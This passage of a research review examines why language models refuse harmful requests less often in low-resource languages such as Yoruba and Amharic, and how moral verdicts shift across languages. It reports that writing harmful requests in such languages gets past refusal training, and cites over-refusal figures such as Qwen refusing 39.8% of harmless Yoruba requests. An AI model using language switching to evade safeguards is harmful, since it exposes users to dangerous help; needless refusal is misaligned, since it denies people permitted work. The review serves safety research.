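The models also refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, compared with 1% in the high-resource ones. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate for any low-resource language in the table, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic it refused slightly more harmless requests than harmful ones. Its refusals in these two languages have almost nothing to do with harm. Aziz and colleagues therefore subtract the harmless refusal rate from the harmful one and call the difference selectivity.

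The exact rates also depend on which model judges the responses. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge responses to an extended version of a dataset from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had translated the responses into English and used a different model to judge them. Both groups gave Llama-3.1-8B 572 harmful requests per language. In German, Wang and colleagues counted 3.5% of the responses as compliance, while Aziz and colleagues counted 18.7% as something other than a refusal. In Yoruba, the figures were 82.9% and 79.2%. The gap between German and Yoruba was large in both studies, at 79.4 points for Wang and colleagues and 60.5 points for Aziz and colleagues.

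### Similar vectors, weaker separation

For each of 14 languages, Wang and colleagues built a mean-difference vector from harmful and harmless requests, much as Xu and colleagues did for harmfulness. Wang and colleagues call the vector a refusal direction because they chose the layer and token position where it affected refusal most.

These vectors were nearly parallel across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity was consistently high around layer 12 of 32, where the researchers extracted them. Changes along the English vector also altered how often models refused in other languages, so the similarity affects behavior.

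The method may make the languages look more alike than they are because, before computing each vector, the researchers dropped the harmful requests that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. The Yoruba vector for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore based on the minority of harmful requests that the model leaned towards refusing, and is of little help in explaining why it didn't lean towards refusing the rest.

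Wang and colleagues explain the failures by weak separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured it with the silhouette score, which for a single request is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the request's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.50 in English, meaning a typical request was about twice as far from the other group as from its own. In German the average was 0.22, or about 1.3 times as far.

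| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, silhouette | Llama-3.1-8B, compliance | Qwen2.5-7B, silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B, compliance | Gemma-2-9B, silhouette | Gemma-2-9B, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
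| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. But among the other languages, higher scores don't consistently correspond to more refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scores 0.32, well above German, even though the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The same mismatch occurs in Qwen. Yoruba has the lowest score only in Gemma.

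Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests lie in a compact cluster, which raises the silhouette score even though the cluster is poorly separated from the harmless requests. This is plausible, since Meyer and Buys found that hidden states are often crowded together in languages with little text. But a wide spread can likewise lower the German score, and German requests may differ more from each other in ways unrelated to harm. The silhouette score uses distances across the whole hidden state, while refusal may depend on only a few directions in it.

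### What safety training changes

Safety training may cause the difference between English and other languages. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared models before and after safety training. They used 5,000 sentences in each of four languages, half of them toxic, and measured how well the toxic and non-toxic sentences separated in the final layer. The table gives silhouette scores for three of the six models they had in both versions.

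| Language | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Gemma-3-12B, before | Gemma-3-12B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| German | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Chinese | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Hindi | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

With safety training, the separation between toxic and ordinary sentences increased most in English in all six models, and it fell in Hindi in four of them. Before safety training, all three models in the table separated the Hindi sentences better than the English ones, so the English advantage appeared later. The sentences differ between languages, so the levels aren't strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that the models could already tell toxic Hindi from ordinary Hindi after pretraining.

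Verma and Bharadwaj read the weaker separation as a flaw in how models represent safety in other languages, which would mean that the models miss the harm. That reading is uncertain because they used the final layer. A model's last hidden state mostly determines the next word it will write, so after safety training it may reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Weak separation there could mean that the model missed the harm, or that it detected the harm in an earlier layer and will answer anyway. The study tested toxic sentences rather than requests, and it didn't compare the separation with refusal rates. Verma and Bharadwaj also class Hindi, Chinese and German as medium-resource languages.

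*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reports that models' representations of harmful and harmless requests are closer together in low-resource languages than in English, and that the size of this difference correlates strongly with how often harmful requests succeed. Training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to close the difference reduced success rates in low-resource languages to nearly zero. This looks promising as a remedy but is weaker evidence about the cause, because increasing the separation would help whether a model had failed to detect the harm or had detected it too weakly to refuse.

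### Harm detected but below the threshold

Aziz and colleagues argue that the models usually detect the harm. They used harmful and harmless requests from the ten high-resource languages to compute one harmfulness vector for each model. A request's harmfulness score is the dot product of its hidden state with this vector. For each of the 23 languages, they measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one; guessing would give 0.5. Most languages were above 0.85, and the weakest low-resource results were still far above chance. Some of the high figures come from languages in which the model refused few of the harmful requests.

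However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. This could matter if a model refuses only requests that score above a fixed threshold. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the threshold is 3. In English, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 5, so the model refuses most of the harmful ones. In another language, harmless requests still average 0 but harmful ones average 2.8, so the model answers most of the harmful ones, even though a threshold of 1.5 would separate the two groups well. Recognition accuracy could be close to 100% in both languages, because it depends only on whether the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one, not on whether either score reaches 3.

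The same mechanism could explain why Llama-2-chat complied with many harmful requests in Catalan even though harmfulness was easy to read from its hidden states.

The high figures may partly reflect differences in topic rather than harmfulness, because the harmful and harmless test requests come from different collections. The harmfulness pairs of Xu and colleagues have the same problem. Aziz and colleagues repeated the test with two other sets of harmful requests. MultiJail consists of English requests translated by native speakers, and IndoSafety covers Indonesian and related languages, with some requests written by local speakers. For Gemma, the best classifier was right 93% of the time on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety, giving harmful and harmless requests equal weight. These results make Google Translate an unlikely explanation for the original result. Topic could still be part of the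 explanation, because neither set includes harmless requests and the researchers reused those from their main dataset.

### Repair by recalibration

If low scores cause the failures, raising them should restore refusals without teaching the model anything new about harm. Aziz and colleagues built a repair on this idea. A small classifier uses the model's hidden state to label each request as harmful or harmless. For harmful requests, the repair adds the harmfulness vector while the model generates its answer, which pushes the score towards the range that leads to refusal in high-resource languages. For harmless requests, it reduces the signal to avoid needless refusals.

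The classifier learns from requests in the ten high-resource languages. It also gets 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples for each low-resource language, mainly to correct its threshold. In the invented example, they would move the threshold from 3 to about 1.5. The model's own weights stay the same.

The table shows average selectivity over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | No repair | Repair without examples from the language | Repair with 64 examples from the language |
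|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the examples, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. The repair closed roughly half of the gap with high-resource languages, where the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9%. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. An existing steering method called CAST, adapted to use the same examples, reached an average selectivity of 33.6, about the same as with no repair.

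In Llama, the repair made things worse until the classifier was given examples from the low-resource language. A harmfulness threshold learned from high-resource languages therefore doesn't always suit low-resource ones, which fits the idea that scores shift between languages.

The failures that remained after the repair differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of them were requests that the classifier had wrongly judged harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model still didn't refuse after the repair added the vector. In Llama, the split was about even. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests but the model refused only 32%. A low harmfulness score can't be the whole problem in such cases, because the repair had already raised it.

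The repair also raised refusal rates on the Indonesian set, from 6–16% of harmful requests across the three models to 60–89%. The starting rates are lower than the average for the six low-resource languages on the main dataset, even though Indonesian has plenty of text online. The Indonesian set includes less blatant harms, such as privacy violations and misleading information, so the kind of harm probably matters as much here as the language.

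These figures may make the models look slightly better at refusing than they are. Human reviewers agreed with 92.5% of the 600 GPT-4o-mini judgments they checked, but in most of the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had counted a response as a refusal and the reviewers had not.

### A refusal step separate from harm

The repair's failures in Qwen suggest that something can go wrong after a model has detected harm. In the preprint *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for that later step mainly in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indic languages, with a partial check on a second model.

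Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token through only six of them. Kompella and Mahajan tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart. This pairing makes it harder for a vector to separate harmful from harmless requests by topic alone, which is an advantage over the data of Aziz and colleagues.

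In layer 11 of 19, the harm vectors for English and the Indic languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, and those for different Indic languages 0.95. The English vector had a length of 37.4 and the Indic ones 22 to 25, so the average harmful and harmless requests were about 60% to 67% as far apart in the Indic languages as in English. A probe was also about seven percentage points more accurate in English. The model seems to detect the same thing in every language, but more weakly outside English, which resembles the downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found in other models.

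Kompella and Mahajan then compared responses in which the model refused with responses in which it complied. They call the average difference between the hidden states for the two groups the refusal direction. Wang and colleagues use the same name for the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which is closer to Kompella and Mahajan's harm vector. The near-parallel vectors in one study and the cosine of 0.90 in the other are therefore evidence about how similarly models represent harmful requests across languages, but neither result shows that models turn those representations into refusals in the same way.

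In Sarvam-30B, the refusal step was nearly perpendicular to the harm vector, with a cosine between 0.04 and 0.15 at layer 11 in all six languages. The size of the step grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18. The researchers measured the harm vector at the end of the request and the refusal step later, where the model gives its verdict, which could explain part of the mismatch between the two directions.

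Detecting harm still influences refusal, even though the harm and refusal directions differ. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal throughout the response, the model refused 65% of the harmful Indic requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random vector of the same size caused refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. When they strengthened the signal only once, before the response began, the effect faded within about two layers. The model therefore seems to need the harm signal repeatedly as it writes.

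The late processing also differed by language. For each language and layer, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. The English list shared five to seven experts with each Indic list in layer 11 but at most two in layer 18, about what chance would produce. They suggest this explains why refusal can fail in one language and work in another. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model that complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indic languages and 7% in English.

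The low overlap could also arise because no expert in layer 18 is strongly correlated with harm. The top ten in each language would then be close to arbitrary, so the lists would rarely match. Researchers could test the proposed explanation by directing an Indic request through the experts that handle harm in English and checking whether the model then refuses.

Sarvam-30B may also be a poor guide to other models. Its developers built it for Indic languages, so those languages may not be low-resource for this model. It writes out its reasoning before answering, and over 90% of that reasoning is in English script even when the request is in an Indic language. A model that answers directly in Tamil might connect harm to refusal differently.

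Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to study the same three models as Aziz and colleagues in eight languages, none of which is in Aziz and colleagues' low-resource group. They looked for features that predict whether the model's response will be harmful, so these features relate more to how the model acts than to whether it detects harm. In all three models, the features were most informative in late layers. In Llama and Qwen, they were entangled there with features that identify the language, but in Gemma they were largely separate.

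Gemma is also the model whose refusals hold up best in low-resource languages. A language-independent refusal step would explain this, but with only three models it could easily be a coincidence. In all three models, the languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, which agrees with the results from Sarvam-30B.

### Evidence against a shared harm vector

The results so far suggest that models represent harm in much the same direction in every language, but *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, found almost no similarity. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using prompts that native speakers had corrected or rewritten. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared the average difference between harmful and safe prompts in each language with the same difference in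 English. For directly translated prompts, the cosine was between −0.15 and 0.14 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 0.46 for Swahili in Llama.

This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, who used a vector built from high-resource languages to detect harmfulness in Amharic and Swahili, in largely the same models. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because two vectors at right angles can both separate the same groups. But they suggest opposite answers to whether the concept is represented in the same way across languages.

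The prompts may explain part of the difference. Oppong and colleagues used questions from a dataset of requests that models shouldn't answer, which tend to be less blatant than instructions to commit a crime. Their vectors also depend on the safe prompts. If the safe prompts in Twi differ from the English ones in subject or style, the vectors will diverge even if the model represents the harmful prompts identically. The safe prompts also affect the comparison within each language, where the vectors for literal and culturally adapted prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Both vectors come from subtracting the same safe prompts, which makes them similar whatever the harmful prompts contain.

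The way models split words is another possible cause. Oppong and colleagues warn that the models break Amharic into so many fragments that this probably distorts the hidden states before any question of safety arises.

Native speakers also read the responses, and their notes help separate the causes. Mistral answered one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had clearly understood the request. Qwen2.5 often produced corrupted Amharic script or drifted into Chinese and Japanese. It may have refused so few harmful Amharic requests, even after Aziz and colleagues had strengthened the harm signal, because it couldn't write a refusal in Amharic. These garbled responses count as failures to refuse, but they give the user no help, and calling them safety failures of either kind would be misleading.

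### Telling the two explanations apart

The evidence rules out the simplest version of missed harm, in which a model has no information about harm in a low-resource language. Detection may still be worse than in English, since scores were lower in the models that Aziz and colleagues tested and the Indic harm vectors in Sarvam-30B were shorter than the English one. A harmful request that scores 2.8 instead of 5 could be described as half-missed or as detected and ignored, and the choice is partly a matter of wording. Verma and Bharadwaj would probably call it weak separation, while Aziz and colleagues call it a failure to act.

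For a sharper comparison, researchers could select harmful requests in English and Khmer that a model scores the same, and compare how often it refuses them. If the rates match, the weaker signal explains the refusal gap, and improving detection should close it. If the model still refuses less often in Khmer, the fault lies in a later step. Qwen still answered some requests after the repair, which already suggests a later fault in that model, whereas in most of Gemma's failures the classifier had missed the harm.

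Researchers could test the same thing more directly by running a harmful request in Khmer and replacing its hidden state in a middle layer with that of the English version. If the model then refuses in Khmer, the Khmer state lacked something that the English one had. If it still answers, the later layers don't turn the harm signal into a refusal in that language. Oppong and colleagues recommend this type of experiment.

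Both tests need better requests than most of these studies used. Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one on the same subject, as in the Sarvam-30B study, and native speakers should write or check both. Native speakers should also sort the responses into refusals, useful answers and useless text, because a low refusal rate in Amharic or Yoruba currently doesn't distinguish between the last two.

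## Whether shared concepts lead to the same moral judgements

To judge a moral dilemma, a model has to detect harm and also weigh considerations against each other, such as loyalty to a brother against honesty towards parents. It could represent both concepts the same way in English and Chinese but weigh them differently in each language. Researchers usually test a model's moral judgements by asking it the same questions in several languages and comparing the answers.

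### Questionnaires and trolley problems from 2024

Three studies from 2024 tested models that are well out of date, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a psychological questionnaire of 36 statements about moral foundations. The questionnaire splits fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where rewards match effort. The models rated how well each statement described them, from 1 to 5. Aksoy ran the questionnaire 100 times per model in each of eight languages. He then compared English, French, Spanish and Russian with Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese. The table shows how much higher the average rating was in the first four languages.

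| Foundation | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mistral NeMo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Equality | −0.48 | −0.08 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Authority | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

If the models had learned the values of each language's speakers, the differences should have the same direction in every model. They do for care, but not for equality or authority. Mistral NeMo and Llama-3.1 rated all six foundations higher in the first group, which looks more like a tendency to choose higher numbers in some languages than a set of values. Aksoy also compared the models' answers with human answers in six of the languages and found them closer in English than in Arabic or Japanese.

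The other two studies used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from over 200 countries decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) put 6,500 such scenarios to five models in ten languages. The models' preferences varied between languages and differed from people's. Llama 3, for example, preferred saving fewer people over more.

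*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. It measured six preferences, such as how often a model spares humans over pets or the young over the old, and compared them with the answers of people in the countries where each language is spoken. Few models matched people well overall. But the study found no strong evidence that models matched people less well in languages with little available text, which is surprising because models refuse harmful requests much less reliably in those languages.

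The simplicity of the scenarios may explain this. The English versions use only 61 different words, and a model that can interpret the Swahili words for "boy", "dog" and "doctor" can probably interpret most of the choices. If models' judgements match people's poorly even in large languages, there is also less room for the match to be worse in small ones.

### Thirteen open models in six languages

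*One Model, Many Morals* is a broader comparison of newer models. It tests 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, eight of them from 2026, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

The correct answers in the four tests come from different groups of people. MoralExceptQA has 148 English scenarios about when breaking a rule is acceptable. ETHICS, which also supplied three of Xu and colleagues' seven concepts, has English judgments about everyday acts. CMoralEval has Chinese scenarios and judgments. The researchers machine-translated these three tests into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has 194 dilemmas per language, with judgments by speakers of that language.

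The table shows the 13 models' average scores on the commonsense part of ETHICS and the other three tests, calculated from the paper's results for each model. The score is the weighted F1, which combines the share of a model's verdicts of each kind that are correct with the share of cases of that kind that it identifies. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5 if the correct answers are evenly split.

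| Language | MoralExceptQA (English judgments) | ETHICS, commonsense (English judgments) | CMoralEval (Chinese judgments) | UniMoral (native judgments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

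The researchers conclude that English generally does best regardless of whose judgments count as correct. The Chinese test gives little support for this, because scores are near chance in the best languages and below chance in the rest. The small English lead also comes from three Gemma models that scored 0.70 to 0.82. The nine models from other families averaged 0.48 in Chinese and 0.44 in English.

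The native test is more important, because neither translation nor foreign judgments can explain a low score on it. But the Hindi average of 0.32 is too low to reflect a difference in values, because a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33 if the correct answers were evenly split. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less.

The answer format is a more likely cause of these scores than weak Hindi, which doesn't fully explain them either. Gemma-4-26B scored 0.93 in Hindi on commonsense morality and 0.88 on the justice part of ETHICS, so it can presumably read a Hindi dilemma, but it scored 0.13 on both the deontology part and the native dilemmas. The models had to return their verdict as a number in a fixed structure, following separate instructions for each test and language. In one example from the paper, the software couldn't find a verdict in the Hindi answer.

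Two Llama models did not score low in Hindi or Arabic. Llama-3.3-70B scored between 0.67 and 0.76 on the native dilemmas in all six languages, and Llama-3.1-8B scored higher in Arabic (0.90) and Hindi (0.79) than in English (0.77). The low averages therefore don't show that models in general can't match the judgments of Hindi or Arabic speakers.

Verdicts also differ between languages in which models do well. On the two tests with English judgments, the models changed their verdict on 18% of items between English and Spanish, and on 21% between English and Chinese. In one example, someone stops exercising because their trainer has overworked herself and is taking a break. A model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic. In Russian, it accepted the excuse because the break might mean the trainer was inefficient, which was not the reason it gave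 in English.

### How the researchers compared the reasoning

To find out whether models reason alike when their verdicts differ, the researchers collected written explanations from Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best average score. They used Llama-3.3-70B to rate how strongly each explanation drew on each of ten ethical theories and to mark which of 15 reasoning steps it contained, such as identifying the people affected or weighing consequences. A human expert annotated 40 of the explanations, half of them in Hindi, and these annotations largely matched Llama's.

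Utilitarianism was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, with 38% to 56% of the total weight. In Hindi, deontology was the most common, with 38%. Most of the reasoning steps were also similar across languages, though explanations in Arabic discussed the people affected more often and those in Hindi stated a clear decision less often. *One Model, Many Morals* therefore describes the reasoning as more alike across languages than the verdicts.

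The instructions may have created part of this similarity. Several of them named an ethical theory and told the model to apply it. For example, the Hindi instructions for the utilitarianism test told the model to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Explanations that follow such instructions will mention the same theories in every language, even if the model would not have mentioned them otherwise. The comparison is also between the reasoning of one model and the verdicts of 13, and a written explanation may not describe what led the model to its verdict.

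The researchers also asked whether models repeat moral arguments from their training text. They used OLMo-2-32B, a mainly English model with public training data, and a tool that finds phrases in its answers that appear word for word in that data. They ran the tool on 26,382 English answers and about 7,000 in the other languages.

Only about 3% of the words in the English answers belonged to matching phrases, and the share was similarly low in other languages. The overlap was almost the same for correct and incorrect verdicts. The matches usually came from pages in the language of the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish, among pages with a known address). The researchers conclude from this that the model forms similar moral abstractions from different texts rather than copying.

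The 3% figure is weaker evidence against copying than it appears, because the researchers set the tool to limit how densely matches could occur in an answer. The tracing also shows only where phrases occur, and a model can learn a moral view from many texts without repeating a phrase from any of them. The matched pages often had little to do with morality. The most frequent ones included, for Spanish, an aviation history blog and, for Chinese, an article about a restaurant's design.

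### The language of the dilemma and the language of reasoning

When a model judges a dilemma written in Chinese, it normally also reasons in Chinese. If its verdict differs from the one it gives in English, the cause could be how it reads the dilemma or how it reasons about it. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated these causes by giving models each dilemma in both languages and telling them to reason about each version once in English and once in Chinese.

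The researchers took 847 English dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They adapted 1,048 Chinese dilemmas from CMoralEval to the same format. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, completed all four combinations.

The main measure is the condemnation rate, the percentage of dilemmas in which the model decides that the narrator acted wrongly. Ernie-4.5-21B, from the Chinese company Baidu, had these rates on the Reddit dilemmas:

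| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Chinese dilemma | 57.4 | 30.9 |

Ernie was the extreme case. Changing the reasoning language moved its rate by 21.2 points for English dilemmas and 26.5 for Chinese ones, while changing the dilemma's language moved it by 2.5 and 2.8 points. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average effect of 7.16 points for the reasoning language and 3.46 for the dilemma's language. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, the effects were 6.88 and 3.34 points.

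The exact sizes are uncertain, because the paper's condemnation rates for each model don't reproduce these averages. Those rates give effects of 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese-origin ones. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations. It also had the larger effect when the researchers repeated the Reddit experiment using Google Translate instead of a language model to translate, with effects of 7.8 and 3.4 points over eight models. Ernie accounts for much of the difference between those two effects, which would be 4.9 and 2.9 points without it.

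A condemnation rate can hide changes in individual verdicts. If a model becomes harsher on 50 dilemmas and more lenient on another 50, its rate can stay the same even though 100 verdicts changed. The dilemma's language and the reasoning language affect individual verdicts about equally. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language reversed 18.3% of verdicts on average, and changing the reasoning language reversed 17.8%. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. Reasoning in Chinese shifts the condemnation rate because it tends to make verdicts more lenient, while changing the dilemma's language shifts verdicts in both directions, so its effects on the rate largely cancel out.

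Many of the dilemmas are close calls, so rewording one in English might also change the verdict. A comparison with English paraphrases would show how many of these reversals come from the change of language.

#### Severity and priorities

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used different moral considerations in each language. Five language models scored each dilemma for the moral foundations in the narrator's account, with authority split into family and society. For each model and language combination, the researchers then fitted the equation

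log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇

Here P is the probability that the model condemns the narrator, x₁ to x₇ are the dilemma's scores on the seven considerations, and b₁ to b₇ measure how strongly each affects the verdict. The constant b₀ is the model's general severity.

The order of the seven weights stayed much the same across the language combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The constant changed more. For Ernie, it fell from 0.22 with everything in English to −0.94 with everything in Chinese, which lowers the probability of condemnation from 55% to 28% for a dilemma that scores zero on every consideration. The researchers conclude that the models keep their moral priorities but apply them more leniently in Chinese.

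The explanations sometimes suggest a larger change. In one dilemma, a couple ask their guests, a married pair, to stop showering together. A model that read and reasoned in English condemned the hosts for imposing a needless restriction on people under stress. In Chinese, it sided with the hosts because they are entitled to set house rules and because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". The researchers picked such cases because the considerations shifted a lot between languages, so these cases aren't typical.

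#### Reasoning or role-play

The instruction to reason in Chinese described the model as a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so the model may have role-played a Chinese person as well as switching languages. The researchers tested this on 30 dilemmas by asking three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. This reduced the reversals by 12% to 33%, so role-play may explain some of the effect, but the sample is very small.

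Ernie's results on the Chinese-origin dilemmas are a stronger sign of role-play. Ernie never complied when told to reason in English about them, yet it condemned 43.6% of narrators, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the instruction itself must have caused the difference. Among the six models that followed the language instruction at least 94% of the time, changing the reasoning language still had the larger effect, but only 5.2 points compared with 3.5.

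The length of the reasoning could also contribute, since shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The models' Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have reasoned less in Chinese.

### What could lie between a shared concept and a different verdict

Researchers have directly manipulated only one of the possible causes, the language of reasoning, and so far only in English and Chinese. The other main possible causes are weaker comprehension, a different weighting of the same considerations, and cultural associations that the model learned along with a language.

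None of these studies tested comprehension separately. A model that misses a negation or a family relationship in a Hindi dilemma may judge a different situation from the English version. To detect this, researchers could ask factual questions about each dilemma, such as who lied to whom, and compare verdicts only where the model answers correctly in both languages. Jin and colleagues used simple scenarios and found no clear disadvantage for small languages, which would be consistent with comprehension problems causing differences elsewhere.

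The two studies of weighting agree on English and Chinese, the only pair of languages they share. Li and colleagues found stable priorities, while *One Model, Many Morals* reports that the influence of each moral foundation depends on the language. That paper used a dictionary of moral words to score almost 265,000 translated items and tested which foundations predicted that a model would permit an act. Words about loyalty made permission more likely in Hindi but less likely in English. English, Chinese and Russian, however, had the same pattern for all five foundations.

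The results for Hindi, Arabic and Spanish depend on machine translations of single words, and the Hindi results also depend on the doubtful verdicts described above. The weighting may differ in those languages, but this has not been established.

Learned associations are the hardest to isolate. If a model's training texts about household authority were mostly in Chinese, it may associate the topic with the language, so a dilemma about house rules written in Chinese could lead it to consider respect for the host. The remark about Chinese family culture could be an example, or the model could have been playing the role it was given. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a model in English that the people in a dilemma live in China, then comparing its judgement with the one it gives in Chinese when no place is mentioned.

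None of the verdict studies measures concept vectors for the dilemmas it uses. *Same Values, Different Languages?* comes closest to connecting the two lines of work. Its steering test with Chinese value vectors shows that shared directions can influence verdicts, but it doesn't explain why verdicts differ without steering. To investigate that, researchers could compare a model's hidden states on dilemmas it judges differently in English and Chinese. If the hidden states for a dilemma score the same on harm and fairness in both languages, the difference probably arises later, when the model weighs these concepts or writes its answer.

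### Whether verdicts should match

The main argument for giving the same moral judgement in every language is equal treatment. Two people who describe the same conflict deserve the same advice, and they can't see that the language they typed in has changed the answer. A bilingual couple could ask the same model about their quarrel in different languages and each be told that the other is wrong. Where advice affects someone's safety, an arbitrary difference could also harm them.

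The argument for letting verdicts vary is that people don't all live by the same norms. How much adult children owe their parents, or what a host may ask of a guest, depends partly on what the people involved expect of each other. A model that always gave the verdict English-speaking annotators prefer would be consistent, but it would impose one group's customs on everyone. Li and colleagues take no side, but argue that users and developers should at least know when a model's verdicts differ.

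Even if the second argument is right, language is an unreliable signal of which customs apply. Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain may have different customs, and an Indian user may write in English. The hosts in the shower dilemma had posted in English on Reddit, so nothing suggested that Chinese family customs applied to them. The relevant information is where the people live and what they expect. A model could ask for this or take it from the story.

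Respect for local norms also has limits. One preference in the Moral Machine is for saving people of higher social status over those of lower status, such as executives over homeless people. Jin and colleagues use the human answers to describe what people prefer, and warn that these answers don't show how a system should act. A model that copied local majorities would also copy their prejudices. The case for variation is therefore stronger for customs, such as hospitality, than for decisions about whose life to save.

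### Whether the differences follow local norms

Models match native speakers' moral judgments unevenly across languages, with average scores in *One Model, Many Morals* ranging from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi. If models adapted to the people who speak each language, they should match about equally well in every language. The lowest scores probably include many failures to answer properly, so it is better to compare English with languages such as Spanish (0.63) and Russian (0.57).

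The models gave different verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian on only 9% to 13% of the native dilemmas, yet their verdicts matched those of Russian speakers much less well than those of English speakers. If the dilemmas correspond across languages, as this comparison requires, the models may have given the same verdict where speakers of different languages gave different ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because unreadable answers might lower the models' match with speakers without counting as disagreements between languages.

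The researchers also tested whether the moral values of the people who judged the native dilemmas predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no moral foundation predicted them, and care had no significant effect in any of the six languages. With 194 dilemmas per language, the test could easily miss a modest effect. The result would also be more informative if the same test were run on people's own choices, because a value that doesn't predict people's choices can't be expected to predict a model's.

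The Chinese-origin dilemmas of Li and colleagues allow a more direct check. The narrator was wrong in 50% of them, according to the original Chinese labels. In English, all 13 models condemned fewer than 50% of the narrators. A model that adapted to Chinese norms should move closer to 50% when it reads and reasons in Chinese, but 12 of the 13 moved further away. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, went from 34.5% to 32.1%, and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, from 40.4% to 31.4%. The labels come from an exam-like test that the researchers rewrote as personal stories, so they are an imperfect guide to how Chinese people would judge the stories. Even so, it is hard to explain the shift towards leniency as adaptation to Chinese norms.

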